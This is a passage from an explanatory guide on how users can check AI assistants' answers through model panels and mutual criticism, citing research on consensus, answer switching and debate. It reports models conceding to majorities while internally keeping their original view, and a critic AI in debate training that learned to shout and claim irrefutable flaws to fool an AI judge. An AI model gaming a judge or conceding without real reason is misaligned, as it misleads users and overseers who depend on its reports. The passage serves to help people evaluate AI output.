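In panels made up of copies of one model, being outnumbered was more likely to change a right answer than a wrong one. Forcing panels of three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of different models, discussion favored right answers and raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Each judge in these mixed panels also had a different invented personality, so the benefit may not come only from mixing models.

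A model that switches to another answer may not have changed its underlying view. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni (2026) examined the internal activity of small models as they adopted a unanimous majority's answer, and found that they often still represented the premise behind their original answer. The setting also strongly affected which models switched. One model switched on 8% of questions when its earlier answer was visible and on 89% when Ni hid that answer. An assistant's concession can therefore depend on whether its first answer is still in the conversation, which has no bearing on which answer is correct. When an assistant changes its answer, the user should ask it which step was wrong, and check that step.

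### What a user gains from mutual criticism

The home buyer can paste each assistant's answer into a fresh conversation with the other and ask it to criticize the answer. One round is probably enough. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit and that later rebuttals almost never changed the judge's verdict.

How the user words the request to the critic matters more. Suppose an assistant's answer has an 80% chance of being right. If the critic objects to 60% of wrong answers and only 10% of right ones (invented figures), an objection lowers that chance to 40%, and no objection raises it to 90%. But if the user asks "What is wrong with this answer?", the critic may object to nearly everything. If it objects to 95% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, an objection lowers the chance only from 80% to 79%. It is better to ask whether the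 critic agrees and make clear that "yes" is an acceptable answer. Agreement is weaker evidence if the two assistants tend to make the same mistakes.

How forcefully an AI states an objection is no guide to the objection's quality. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes training one AI to solve mathematics problems while another criticised its solutions before an AI judge. This worked better than training the solver without a critic, and recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on an AI judge instead of an answer key. But the critic also learned to write in capitals and to claim it had found catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. The researchers had to limit the length of its visible criticism because, in early runs without a limit, the critic fooled the judge and accuracy collapsed.

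A critic helps most by making a specific claim that the user can check without trusting either assistant, such as that the other answer assumes the homeowner will stay for ten years. A criticism like "This answer oversimplifies a complex structural issue" may also be true, but it gives the homeowner nothing to check.
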